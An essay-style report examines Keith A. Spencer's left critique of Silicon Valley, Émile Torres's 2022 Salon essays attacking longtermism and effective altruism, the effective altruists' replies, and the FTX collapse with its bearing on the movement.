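# Keith A. Spencer, Salon and the left critique of longtermism and effective altruism

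## Spencer's writing on Silicon Valley, 2017 to 2023

Keith A. Spencer is an American journalist who criticizes the technology industry from the left, asking of any company who owns it, who does its work and who gets a say in what it does. He wrote *A People's History of Silicon Valley* and was an editor at the online magazine Salon, where he was the best-known critic of the industry. In 2022 Salon published hostile essays on longtermism, a view about what people today owe to the far future. The most widely discussed one was by the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who is named as its author in the title of an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Thoughts on Emile P. Torres' new article*. No known source connects Spencer with writing or editing that essay.

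Spencer was editor-in-chief of The Bold Italic, a Bay Area culture magazine, before he went to Salon. The exact dates of both jobs are uncertain. A late page of his Salon archive has pictures of James Comey, the FBI director whom Donald Trump fired in May 2017, so Spencer was probably writing there by about then. In January 2019 he was Salon's West Coast cover editor and ran its technology, science and health coverage. Salon's biography now calls him a former senior editor but doesn't say when he left. He also wrote for UnHerd, a British opinion site, whose author page for him lists one essay, "Tech's dark overlords", from 4 February 2019. Besides his tech criticism, Salon's index lists articles by him on melons, *The Lion King* and black holes.

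Effective altruism is a movement that relies on evidence and calculation to find which uses of money and time do the most good. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded it. The philosopher Alice Crary, a critic of the movement, writes in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that it concentrated at first on poverty in the global South and on animals in factory farms. MacAskill co-founded Giving What We Can, the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, which the podcast Clearer Thinking credits with moving over $200 million to charities.

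Earning to give means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. Salon's *Selling longtermism* (2022) notes with disapproval that effective altruists have endorsed working on Wall Street, or even for petrochemical companies, on these grounds.

Longtermism is the view that people today should treat improving the far future as one of their main moral priorities. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our choices today. Crary treats longtermism as an outgrowth of effective altruism.

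An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. According to Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021), the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2002 and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford three years later. The institute took large sums from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and from Elon Musk. Spencer attacked Musk's plans for Mars on other grounds.

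### The argument of the book

Spencer modeled *A People's History of Silicon Valley* on Howard Zinn's *A People's History of the United States*, which told American history from below. Spencer explained his reasoning to Andrew O'Hehir, Salon's executive editor, in Salon's *From apricots to Apple* (2019). O'Hehir admitted at the outset that he was Spencer's boss and called the interview "a total inside job". His questions are friendly, and several contain part of the answer.

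Spencer told O'Hehir that car makers and snack-food makers are "not really fundamentally different" from technology companies, because all of them exist to make money and will do what they can to make it. He points out that before the personal computer, the Santa Clara Valley made semiconductors, and that an early customer was the defence industry, which wanted integrated circuits for its nuclear missiles. Silicon Valley grew up on such contracts and did not start out as a project to better mankind.

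Spencer argues that the industry called "tech" gets credit for progress, whatever its companies are doing, because Western societies use "technology" and "progress" almost as synonyms. He also sees a political cause in the belief, which he says spread after the Cold War, that liberal capitalism had no alternative. Young people who wanted to change the world then looked for hope in business instead of politics. He had met many who studied business or technology for that reason, though he said he would have chosen politics or art himself. He cites Steve Jobs, with his turtlenecks and stage manner, as a man who turned himself into a brand and passed for a visionary.

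The Stanford professor Fred Turner explains the same talk differently. Interviewed for *Don't Be Evil* (2017), he traces the belief that technology is always a force for good to the communalism of the 1960s, which he distinguishes from the New Left and its interest in institutions. On that account, the idealism predates the end of the Cold War, and many who held it were sincere. The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil* goes further, describing a decline from counterculture idealists to greedy monopolists. Spencer sees no such decline, because he thinks the industry was always a business. But his argument does not depend on that view. Even if Turner is right about where the language came from, Spencer's argument can still explain why profitable companies kept using it.

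The last part of Spencer's argument is about the people Silicon Valley harms. He follows the supply chain from the Foxconn factories in China that make Apple products back to the Democratic Republic of Congo, where miners dig the metals for microchips. He argues that users are harmed too, because they lose their privacy. He cites a speaker at a 2005 Stanford conference who foresaw a "participatory panopticon", in which people would volunteer private information to watchers they could not see. Spencer says companies then had to teach people the habit, because they make money from every minute people spend at a screen.

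Spencer also described the harm to local residents, including his own family. He grew up in Arizona, but his father's family had been in California for about six generations and had grown apricots, plums and walnuts. His grandfather, born in Mountain View, was evicted from his home in Menlo Park at 90. The grandfather and his partner tried moving to Chico, in the Central Valley, because they could afford it, but his dementia got worse there. Venture capitalists moved into the Menlo Park house. Spencer remarked that people talk of the "tech community", but no one in it had spoken up for his grandfather.

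This is the most moving part of the conversation, and cause and effect are hardest to establish here. Where housing is scarce, high pay will push out tenants whatever the industry, and we can't tell from one family's eviction how much was due to the companies and how much to landlords and local housing policy. Spencer partly concedes this. When O'Hehir asked whether the industry had caused social fragmentation or merely profited from it, he answered that "we were bound to be" in a far more unequal world anyway, and that tech had thrown "gas on the fire". That claim is more modest and much easier to defend than his biography's line about Silicon Valley "destroying the world".

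Spencer, who studied physics and taught science and mathematics in San Francisco and Menlo Park, also objects to what he calls STEM supremacy, the belief that science, technology, engineering and mathematics are superior forms of knowledge. His fellow physics students thought that because they understood physics they understood the world. He observed that historians do not feel entitled to comment on particle physics. He uses "computationalism" for the related idea that counting whatever one does or thinks is good in itself, and his example is the Apple Watch, which counts its wearer's steps automatically.

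### Climate, celebrity and space

Within six weeks in 2019, Spencer published three essays in Salon that apply these themes to larger questions, in which rich men or their companies offer to look after something that belongs to everybody.

In *Technology won't save us from climate change* (Salon, 2019), Spencer writes that the Roman Republic could have stopped climate change had it understood the causes. He says the solution is simply to give up fossil fuels and plant a huge number of trees, which a state that built aqueducts and roads could have organised. He argues that the obstacle today is political and that the press hides this by presenting the climate as a problem for start-ups, and he quotes five such headlines. His example of how Silicon Valley handles a problem is Juicero, a $400 machine for squeezing packets of juice that customers could have squeezed by hand. He predicts that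 governments will hire technology companies to capture carbon, and that the companies will keep the problem going and collect rent on it for ever, because they would lose their income if they finished.

The Roman comparison is the weakest step. Rome had no power stations or petrol engines to replace. A modern country that gives up fossil fuels needs other machines to do the same work, so the political decision Spencer wants would require an enormous engineering programme. Trees are also a less certain remedy than he suggests. In Climate One's *Turning Air into Stone*, Angela Anderson of the World Resources Institute puts emission cuts first and calls natural carbon removal essential, but warns that wildfires and pests threaten the forests it depends on. Whether Spencer's prediction holds depends largely on the contract. A company that earns a fee per tonne has an incentive to remove carbon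 quickly, at least until the work runs short. One might also expect a socialist to raise the option of government-owned plants.

Spencer's suspicion of technological promises has better support. Lancaster University's *Why relying on new technology won't save the planet* reports Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson's finding that a long cycle of such promises, from nuclear fusion to machines that remove carbon from the air, has helped to delay action on climate change. Accepting this finding is compatible with wanting carbon-removal machines.

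Salon's *Why Jeffrey Epstein surrounded himself with scientists* (2019) appeared nine days after the financier and sex offender died in jail. Epstein's circle included Stephen Hawking, Murray Gell-Mann, Stephen Jay Gould and Oliver Sacks, and Spencer claims Epstein wanted them for their fame. He borrows the term "star system" from 1930s Hollywood, where studios sold films on actors' celebrity more than their skill. Science should instead put every hypothesis through the same tests. Spencer argues that people hesitate to criticise scientific stars, so bad ideas last longer than they should and good but lesser-known scientists miss promotion. He takes care to say that Epstein's guests were not bad scientists.

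Spencer cites a 2011 piece in the *Minnesota Review* by the critic Jeffrey J. Williams to show that academic stars exist. To show that they do harm, he offers a weak analogy with Donald Trump's celebrity in the 2016 election. He names no failed theory that survived because its author was famous. A guest list reflects the host's tastes and is weak evidence of how laboratories judge results.

Spencer's omission of Epstein's money is more surprising, because he usually traces funding. Neuman and Berger (2026), in *Epstein used his ties to Nobel laureate scientists to try to rebuild his image*, recount that Epstein funded research and created a 2006 conference in the US Virgin Islands, which the physicist Lawrence Krauss organised and Hawking attended. Spencer's essay does not mention the motive given in their title. Scientific American's *Why did Jeffrey Epstein cultivate famous scientists?*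 asks whether he wanted famous friends or wanted to shape science itself. The simplest explanation it offers, in a passage reproduced by the blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours, is that he collected prominent people because appearing influential attracted investors. So Spencer was probably right that fame was the attraction, but he did not consider what Epstein meant to do with it or what scientists would do for a patron.

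Of Spencer's writing from this period, his 2019 Salon essay *"Ad Astra" feels like ruling class propaganda* comes closest to the later dispute over humanity's future. It reviews a film in which Brad Pitt plays an astronaut working for a well-funded public agency, in a solar system with a comfortable middle class. Spencer finds this so unlikely that he reads it as reassurance from the studio's owners that nothing needs to change. Citing the economist Thomas Piketty, he argues that the American middle class of 1945 to 1975 was a historical accident that depended on the labour movement, the Cold War and the postwar economy, and that the wealthy have been undoing it since. If present trends continue, he expects "space feudalism", in which libertarian billionaires such as Musk and Jeff Bezos run colonies for rich tourists and poor people do the work. He writes that conditions in an Amazon warehouse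 are already bad and would be worse on a Bezos-owned space station, where the employer would also own the oxygen.

Spencer's reading of the film is shaky as criticism. His only evidence of what the studio intended is that he could "almost feel" its executives thinking it, and the more realistic alternative he offers is a video game, *Tacoma*. A reviewer at Futurism took the opposite view, that the film shows an off-world economy falling apart, "like your hometown after the factory closed".

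The labour argument is sound and does not depend on the film. A worker who cannot leave and who relies on the employer for air has almost no bargaining power. Scientific American's *Musk and Bezos Offer Humanity a Grim Future in Space Colonies* later made much the same case, and added that Florida had passed a law shielding SpaceX and other companies from liability. But it is doubtful that private colonies will exist at all. Jacobin's *We Don't Need Elon Musk to Explore the Solar System* (2021), also from the left, argues that settling space will take so many generations that only the public sector could do it. If that is right, the public settlement Spencer dismisses is the only kind that could happen.

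Spencer mentions in the review that he had written about space feudalism before. He may mean Salon's *Against Mars-a-Lago* or Jacobin's *Keep the Red Planet Red* (2017). Both fit, but it is unconfirmed that he wrote either, and their arguments should not be attributed to him until a byline confirms it. Paste's *Mars Colonization Is the Wrong Kind of Progress* summarises the Jacobin essay, without naming its author, as a case for public money and democratic control in space.

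In the Salon piece, Spencer compares SpaceX with the East India Company, which took over the government of Bengal in 1765 and plundered it. Mars has no population to tax, as Spencer more or less admits, so the comparison has to rest on the settlers' own employees, where it is stronger. Musk hoped for a fare of $200,000, and an employer who had paid that to bring out a housekeeper would want it back in years of service, which is how indentured labour used to work. Musk also suggested that a foundation might run the colony. Spencer answers that "a private foundation is not a democracy" and that large ones, including the Gates Foundation, often do what their donors want. The left critique of existential-risk philanthropy, meaning private giving intended to reduce existential risks, could make the same point, but Spencer's argument here is about who would govern Mars, not about existential risk.

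Yet existential risk is the reason Musk gives. He wants a settlement on Mars because a species on two planets is less likely to die out, as the Oxford blog Practical Ethics explains in a post about an attack on the idea in *The Economist*. In 2021 he defended his fortune in similar terms, saying he was accumulating resources to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". Someone who gives great weight to preventing extinction could accept everything Spencer's review says about oxygen and wages and still reply that a badly governed colony protects the species better than no colony. To answer, a critic would have to show that the colony could not survive without Earth, that the money would prevent more deaths if spent here, or that protecting the species does not justify taking away other people's freedom. Spencer does not address existential risk in the review and makes none of these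 arguments.

Web searches for Spencer's name together with longtermism, effective altruism and Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, found nothing by him on any of them. However, the searches did not turn up his Substack or any articles for Al Jazeera, and none covered the magazine *Dissent* or paired his name with MacAskill or AI risk. An attack on effective altruism could easily be built from his dislike of computationalism and his distrust of billionaires, but it would not be his own.

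## Salon's case against longtermism, 2022

Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, wrote all four of the essays against longtermism that Salon published between April and September 2022. The first, *Elon Musk, Twitter and the future* (30 April), attributed Musk's desire to buy Twitter to longtermism. *How Elon Musk sees the future* (17 July) set out the philosophy behind that explanation, and in it Torres confirmed having written the April article. *Understanding "longtermism"* (20 August), the most widely discussed of the four, dealt more with the philosophers than with Musk. It appeared four days after William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out in the United States. *Selling longtermism* (10 September) was about longtermism's publicity.

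The essays repeat one another, quotations included, and the arguments in them are of very uneven quality.

### The arithmetic of future lives

Torres's main complaint is that longtermists can outweigh any amount of present suffering by counting people who do not exist yet. The April Salon essay cites Bostrom's estimate that 10^58 people could live in the future, most of them as simulations inside vast computers. By that estimate, helping even a tiny fraction of them would mean helping more people than are now alive. In July Torres argued that racism, genocide and any climate disaster that leaves enough survivors therefore become lower priorities for longtermists, because none of them is likely to stop humanity from spreading through space.

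Bostrom has a more careful version that needs no simulations. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes it from Bostrom's 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority". Bostrom leaves out space colonies and software minds and still puts 10^16 human lives at stake. A billion people at a time, each living for a century, would add up to that number over a billion years. One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10^-8, so an action that lowers existential risk by that much is worth

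10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 expected lives,

which is a hundred million, or a hundred times a million. "Expected" means weighted by probability. The action will almost certainly save nobody, but in the very unlikely case that it makes the difference, it saves everyone who would ever have lived. Apply the same reduction to the eight billion people alive today and it comes to 80 lives. Nearly all the value lies with people who have not been born.

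A writer in The Conversation recommends that readers who dislike such results examine the moral and empirical assumptions behind them before giving up on calculation. Bostrom's result depends on several assumptions, including that people matter equally whenever they live. Torres accepts that one, and wrote in Current Affairs in 2021 that we should care as much about people a couple of billion years from now as about people today, and should make sacrifices for them.

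Torres disagrees with Bostrom about what we owe to people who may never exist. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, so failing to create a happy person is a loss in the same way as a death. In the July Salon essay, Torres objects that this treats people as "containers" for value, when they ought to matter for their own sake. The word comes partly from Bostrom, whose "Letter from Utopia" has a blissful posthuman tell the reader that "your container could not hold even a small splash of my joy". A critic who gives no weight to creating people can count only the 80 lives. Effective altruists challenge that position by asking us to imagine that everyone on Earth turns out to be sterile. Nobody would die early, yet most of us would think that something had gone badly wrong, beyond the disappointment of would-be parents. A sensible critic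 would probably admit that failing to create people is a real loss, but refuse to count it as equal to the same number of deaths.

The figure of 10^16 can also be challenged, because it assumes that humanity lasts. Thorstad argues that estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are inflated, beginning with how risk accumulates from century to century. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. If every later century were as dangerous, humanity would survive only about five more on average. At a billion people a century, that makes roughly five billion future lives, and Bostrom's reduction in risk would be worth about 50 lives instead of a hundred million. Longtermists answer that the danger is peculiar to our time and that a species which survives it will be much safer. They may be right, but their argument then depends on a forecast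 about the next ten million centuries, for which nobody has good evidence.

Finally, someone has to know that an action lowers the risk by 10^-8, which is far too small a change to measure. In the September Salon essay, Torres says Ord chose his one-in-six estimate arbitrarily. Torres contrasts it with the futurist Bruce Tonn's guess that the risk of human extinction is between one in tens of millions and one in tens of billions. On Tonn's numbers, Bostrom's "mere" millionth of a percentage point ranges from a tenth of the total risk to more than all of it.

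MacAskill and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves had repeated Bostrom's calculation with 10^14 future lives, so that the same reduction in risk equals a million lives saved. In Torres's best-known illustration of the objection, published in Current Affairs, the two must choose between a button that saves a million living people and one that very slightly raises the chance that the 10^14 will exist. By their calculation the buttons are equally good, so they would have to toss a coin. Hardly anyone else would, but the example conflates two objections. People may prefer the first button because its beneficiaries already exist, or because it is certain to work. Someone with only the second reason would also refuse to gamble on a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of living people, so their objection is not specific to longtermism.

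### Musk and the appeal to billionaires

Musk says that his companies are philanthropy. In the April Salon essay, Torres argues that only longtermism makes sense of this claim, given that Musk was prepared to spend $44 billion on Twitter after dangling and then withdrawing $6.6 billion to feed people close to famine. Torres calls longtermism "ethics as capitalism" because longtermists try to maximise the number of happy people the way a company maximises profit. Torres also argues that the doctrine flatters the rich, who can use it to excuse themselves from worrying much about poverty and to believe they are better people for attending to something grander.

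There is good evidence that Musk likes longtermism. In 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a longtermist organisation. In May 2022 he retweeted a post that described Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" as "likely the most important paper ever written". In August he shared a link to MacAskill's book with the comment "Worth reading. This is a close match for my philosophy." MacAskill told an interviewer he worried that people would now mistake longtermism for the Elon Musk worldview.

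It is much harder to show that the doctrine moved Musk to do anything. Torres's evidence that it motivated the Twitter purchase is one remark by Musk about "the future of civilization". Torres also calls him an egomaniac who wants power, which would explain the purchase without longtermism. Musk's plans for Mars are no better as evidence. According to "Astronomical Waste", every second's delay in colonising our supercluster of galaxies costs about 10^29 potential lives, and Torres connects this with Musk's hurry to reach Mars. Yet Bostrom concludes in the same paper that a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed. Torres agrees with the political theorist Daniel Deudney that colonies on Mars could lead to wars that destroy humanity. If so, a consistent longtermist would oppose Musk's plans to colonise Mars.

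The July Salon essay ends with a better argument. Torres writes that no one should be able to steer the future of humanity alone and without a vote, and that a first step would be for Musk to pay his fair share of tax. This argument does not depend on why Musk bought Twitter or on whether longtermism is true.

Torres and Keith Spencer explain Silicon Valley differently, though neither draws the comparison. Spencer emphasizes profit and gives the industry's ideals little weight, while Torres thinks a billionaire may really believe in an ideal and be more dangerous because of it. Both object to private control over decisions they think should be public.

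### The link to eugenics

Transhumanists want to use technology to re-engineer human beings, and Bostrom is among the most prominent of them. In the August Salon essay, Torres calls transhumanism "the child of eugenics", because the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the term, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Huxley's presidency is weak evidence about anyone writing today.

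Bostrom's own papers are better evidence. In 2002 he listed "dysgenic pressures" as an existential risk, meaning that less intellectually talented people might have more children until we became "a less brainy but more fertile species". He and his colleague Carl Shulman later estimated that embryo selection might raise IQ by as much as 130 points if the best of ten embryos were chosen, ten more were grown from its stem cells, and the process were repeated ten times.

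Torres overstates the implications of Bostrom's 2002 passage. In July they inferred that, for Bostrom, we should worry "just as much" about dysgenics as about nuclear war, but he put the two on one list without ranking them equal. He went on to say that genetic engineering would soon let parents choose such traits for their children, and he did not tell anyone not to reproduce. Still, he treated the eugenicists' central fear as a real possibility, and a critic can object to that without mentioning Huxley. Effective altruists have replied that transhumanism is a fringe interest among longtermists and that medicine has a dark history too. This rebuts the argument of guilt by descent but doesn't defend what Bostrom wrote in 2002. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have since extended the eugenics charge to the companies building artificial general intelligence, in a paper that DAIR's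 *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces.

The most damaging quotation comes from Nick Beckstead, whose 2013 doctoral dissertation is one of longtermism's founding texts. He wrote that "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries innovate more and their workers produce more. His defenders point out that the passage is three sentences in a 198-page dissertation, that he thinks all lives have the same worth in themselves, and that other things are not equal, since a donation goes further in a poor country. While writing the dissertation, he was giving thousands of dollars to fight global poverty, on a student income of about $20,000 a year. This clears Beckstead of indifference to the poor, but his argument still implies that if the far future matters most, how urgently we should save someone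 depends partly on how productive they are.

Elsewhere the August essay relies heavily on association. Torres cites the economist Robin Hanson, who suggested stocking refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers in case civilisation collapses, then goes through his offensive blog posts. Torres also makes plain mistakes. Greaves said in an interview that there is a clear place for transferring money from rich countries to the global poor, but that on longtermist reasoning "something else" might be better still. Torres tells Salon's readers that this means transferring wealth from the poor to the rich. Nothing in the quotation supports this, and Greaves could just as well have meant spending on existential risk.

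### MacAskill's book and the milder doctrine

*What We Owe the Future* rests on three claims: future people count, there could be a great many of them, and we can affect how their lives go. MacAskill concludes that improving the long-term future is *a* key moral priority. He argues that we can do this by preventing extinction or permanent collapse, or by changing the values that later generations inherit. His historical example of changing values is the abolition of slavery, which has lasted and which he thinks might never have happened. He fears that some future power, perhaps with the help of advanced AI, could lock in its own values for an extremely long time. He ranks engineered pathogens and misaligned AI as the greatest extinction threats, though he thinks humanity would probably recover from a collapse. Because so much is uncertain, he recommends taking actions that look good under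 many assumptions, keeping options open, and learning more.

Strong longtermism goes much further. In their 2021 paper defending it, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that we can often begin judging actions by ignoring everything that happens in the first hundred or even thousand years, and that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers". Torres's charge that longtermism neglects poverty and racism is fair against that claim, and so is the example of the two buttons. The charge does not apply to someone who thinks the far future is one important cause among several, and who can fund mosquito nets and pandemic research without calculating how many unborn people count for as much as one living person. Other objections apply to both views. Nobody can be sure what an action will do in five hundred years, and it is fair to ask who gets to choose the values that later generations will live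 under. The complaint about containers is partly fair. Much of the book is about how well future people will live, but MacAskill also argues that it is a moral loss if people with good lives never come to exist.

In the August essay, Torres attacks the book for worrying about falling population and for suggesting that AI workers or cloned scientists of Einstein's ability could keep research going. Torres also claims that MacAskill's reason for leaving coal in the ground is that survivors of a collapse may need to burn it. In the passage Torres quotes, MacAskill gives two reasons, the warmer climate and the lost fuel.

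In the September Salon essay, Torres argues that the book's moderation is a sales technique. The main evidence is a 2019 post by MacAskill on the Effective Altruism Forum that compares two definitions of longtermism. Under the weaker one, a longtermist is particularly concerned that the long run goes well; under the stronger, we should be *most* concerned about long-run outcomes. MacAskill thought the stronger view "probably right" but settled on the weaker definition because the public and "key decision-makers" found it attractive and because "we'd achieve most of what we want to achieve" if they acted on it. Torres adds that the book mentions digital people only as possible researchers, although MacAskill and Greaves had calculated that the Milky Way could hold 10^45 of them. When asked about this on Reddit, MacAskill said he had wanted to discuss the subject but had run out of space. Torres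 guesses that he was afraid of sounding strange.

This is the best documented of Torres's four main charges, because MacAskill gave his reasons in writing. But Torres's word "concealing" goes too far. The forum is open to anyone, and while promoting the book MacAskill told a journalist that he thought strong longtermism was probably right. An author may also defend the weaker of two claims because it needs fewer assumptions. Still, someone who read only the book could easily underestimate how strong a form of longtermism MacAskill was prepared to accept, and a minister taking advice from longtermists would want to know that. Torres has continued to make the accusation, most recently in Truthdig in October 2025, against the AI-safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

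The September essay contains a more serious story about money. In 2021 Zoe Cremer, then a research scholar at Bostrom's institute, and the political scientist Luke Kemp wrote a paper criticising what they called the techno-utopian approach to existential risk. Cremer says that some senior scholars tried to stop its publication, and privately told her and Kemp that criticising the movement's central figures could cost them funding. This is one side's account, but if it is right, the field's dependence on a few donors was already discouraging criticism from within.

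### The effective altruists' reply

Before the Salon series began, effective altruists had published a long answer to Torres's 2021 essays in Aeon and Current Affairs. They first complained of selective quotation. Torres had quoted Bostrom as saying that priorities one to four should all be to reduce existential risk, but had cut the opening words, "for standard utilitarians". Bostrom was describing what follows from a theory he does not hold. Torres restored the words in the July Salon essay, but a few paragraphs later again treated the ranking as one that longtermists would impose on everybody.

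Torres did not correct another quotation. Bostrom once described a collapse of civilisation from which humanity recovers as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". In his next sentence he suggested that we should perhaps regard both that and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". The effective altruists had already pointed this out, but Torres used the line again in July without the sentence after it, and applied it to the war in Ukraine. Their earlier reply is a complete answer to the July essay on this point.

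The effective altruists also said that Torres had mistaken the longtermists' question, which was where the *next* donation would do most good, not how the world should divide all its money. At the time, longtermist causes received roughly $200 million a year, while philanthropists alone gave between $5 billion and $9 billion to work on the climate. A person who puts a little money into preventing pandemics need not think that floods are unimportant, any more than a campaigner against genocide is indifferent to murder. This is a convincing answer to the charge of callousness, but only while longtermists are few and their budgets small. In the August Salon essay, Torres worried instead about their influence on the United Nations, on governments and on the richest man in the world. A government that adopted strong longtermism would be dividing up a whole budget, not choosing where to send the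 next donation.

The reply came too early to address Musk's endorsement, MacAskill's book or the argument about marketing, but it did discuss the fear that someone might do serious harm for the sake of the far future. It pointed out that longtermists had themselves written about the dangers of fanaticism and warned one another against causing harm in pursuit of good ends, that many of them gave regularly to charity, and that most had come to the subject because they wanted to reduce suffering. That is a reasonable defence of the people involved, but nobody in the movement had the power to make a rich donor heed those warnings.

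## The FTX collapse and the dispute over billionaire philanthropy, 2022 to 2026

Two months after Torres's September essay in Salon, FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's biggest donors, went bankrupt. The left's argument with longtermists, which had mostly concerned people who might exist one day, now also concerned FTX's customers, many of whom had lost their savings.

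### Bankman-Fried and the Future Fund

MacAskill gave his fullest account of the affair in Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), after a law firm had finished investigating FTX's ties to a charity he had helped start. He met Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in 2012, over lunch before a talk on careers. Bankman-Fried told him that he had grown up in a consequentialist household, where people judged actions by their results. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary writes that MacAskill advised Bankman-Fried to earn to give. MacAskill recalls that Bankman-Fried was also considering politics and journalism. Six months later Bankman-Fried had an internship at the trading firm Jane Street, and MacAskill thinks he may have gone on to give away half his pay there, mainly to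 help farm animals.

Bankman-Fried then founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, and, in 2019, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By the end of 2021 investors valued FTX at $40 billion. MacAskill, who had not been in touch with Bankman-Fried during 2020, approached him early in 2021, when the size of Bankman-Fried's fortune was becoming public. Bankman-Fried put Nick Beckstead, whose dissertation Torres later attacked in Salon, in charge of his foundation. In early 2022 MacAskill became an unpaid, part-time adviser. He didn't want the foundation's work on existential risk to carry the name of a crypto company, and at his urging the branch doing that work became the Future Fund.

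The fund pledged $160 million, according to The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism*. Crary, citing *Forbes*, lists $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, which MacAskill advised, and about $7 million for fellowships, prizes and similar spending at these and other organisations with which he had ties. In total, about $36 million, more than a fifth of the pledges, went to organisations connected with MacAskill, who also advised the fund. A small field has few organisations to choose from, but a public body that awarded grants this way would have been expected to justify its choices.

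In November 2022 a leaked Alameda balance sheet frightened FTX's customers into withdrawing their money, and FTX could not pay them. An exchange should be able to, because unlike a bank it should not lend out deposits. MacAskill and four others at the Future Fund resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. The trial judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

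A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts in November 2023, and he was sentenced to 25 years in prison in March 2024, according to Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026). The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, denied him a new trial in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). On 12 June an appeals court upheld both the conviction and the sentence. He had applied for a presidential pardon that week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. There was no news of a decision by early December.

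### Whether the doctrine encouraged the fraud

The simplest accusation is that Bankman-Fried stole money to give it away because he thought enough good could excuse anything. Crary does not accuse him of this, but she says that on longtermist reasoning, preventing extinction would "justify almost any means". She thinks even longtermists who reject violence have built few safeguards into their calculations.

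There is little evidence that Bankman-Fried reasoned this way. MacAskill told Clearer Thinking he had feared that the trial would reveal a spreadsheet weighing the costs and benefits of fraud, but the details persuaded him that there had been no such plan. The appeals court said Bankman-Fried used customers' money for real estate, political contributions and investments. The Future Fund's pledges came to 2 per cent of what customers lost, so charity would explain very little of the loss even if every pledged dollar had come from customers. MacAskill relies on *Why They Do It*, a study of white-collar crime by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School. Soltes found that executives who commit fraud seldom weigh it up carefully. They drift into it, with nobody near them to object.

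MacAskill adds that what happened was wrong even by utilitarian standards. Since John Stuart Mill, utilitarians have advised people to keep to firm moral rules, because anyone who thinks they have found a worthwhile exception is probably mistaken. Before Bankman-Fried founded FTX, someone shared an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument, and Bankman-Fried commented on Facebook that the point was obvious. MacAskill tells this story to defend utilitarianism, but it also shows a weakness in the theory. If the reason for keeping a rule is that breaking it usually turns out badly, the rule will do little to restrain someone who is sure of his own forecasts. MacAskill describes Bankman-Fried as arrogant and unmoved by other people's disagreement.

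A stronger argument concerns risk. The interviewer Spencer Greenberg recalled Bankman-Fried saying that he would bet the whole world on odds slightly in his favour. Suppose a bet has a 51 per cent chance of doubling everything of value and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. The expected result is 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 times the original value, so someone who strictly maximises expected value would accept the bet every time it was offered. After ten rounds the expected result is about 1.22 times the original value, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51^10, or roughly one in 840. People who want money for themselves have a reason to stop early, since a second billion buys them very little that the first did not, but people who are earning to give have less reason to stop, because there are always more people to help.

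Effective altruism may have weakened an ordinary motive for caution without recommending theft. MacAskill partly concedes this. He worries that Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk played a part, and perhaps also "moral licensing", the tendency of people who have done something good to feel entitled to do something bad, though he isn't sure how reliable the psychological research behind that idea is. Effective altruism plausibly contributed to the disaster, but this hasn't been demonstrated, and plenty of traders have gambled with clients' money just to earn a bonus.

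Bankman-Fried's crimes do not change the moral standing of future people, so they have no bearing on whether longtermism is true. They have slightly more bearing on its practical side. In *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, the philosophers Táíwò and Stein remark that fraud at a crypto company is far likelier than a robot apocalypse, and mock effective altruists for pretending they can manage the apocalypse. Professional investors missed the fraud too, but longtermists ask donors to trust their judgement about rare catastrophes, and in 2022 they failed to foresee a fairly common kind of catastrophe in their own finances. That is a reason to trust their forecasts somewhat less, though it does not show how dangerous a pandemic or an AI system would be.

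### Donors and scrutiny

Táíwò and Stein focus more on how money affected the movement. They write that philanthropy has a simple power structure in which "the haves give, the have-nots receive", and a donor who dislikes the work can stop paying for it. They argue that effective altruism's insistence on evidence should have protected it from donors' whims, but longtermism instead gave technology billionaires a scientific-looking reason to fund their pet projects. They point out that in 2021 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave $80 million to study risks from advanced AI and $30 million to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Malaria killed about 627,000 people in 2020.

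The comparison is less damning than it looks, because it is between a whole field of research and one charity. It also doesn't show that Moskovitz's preferences decided the matter, since his staff's arguments might have. The New Republic offers similar evidence, having found five posts about economic inequality on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared with 39 on blockchain and 205 on wild animal welfare. Members' own interests must explain much of that, since presumably few billionaires were asking for more posts about wild animals.

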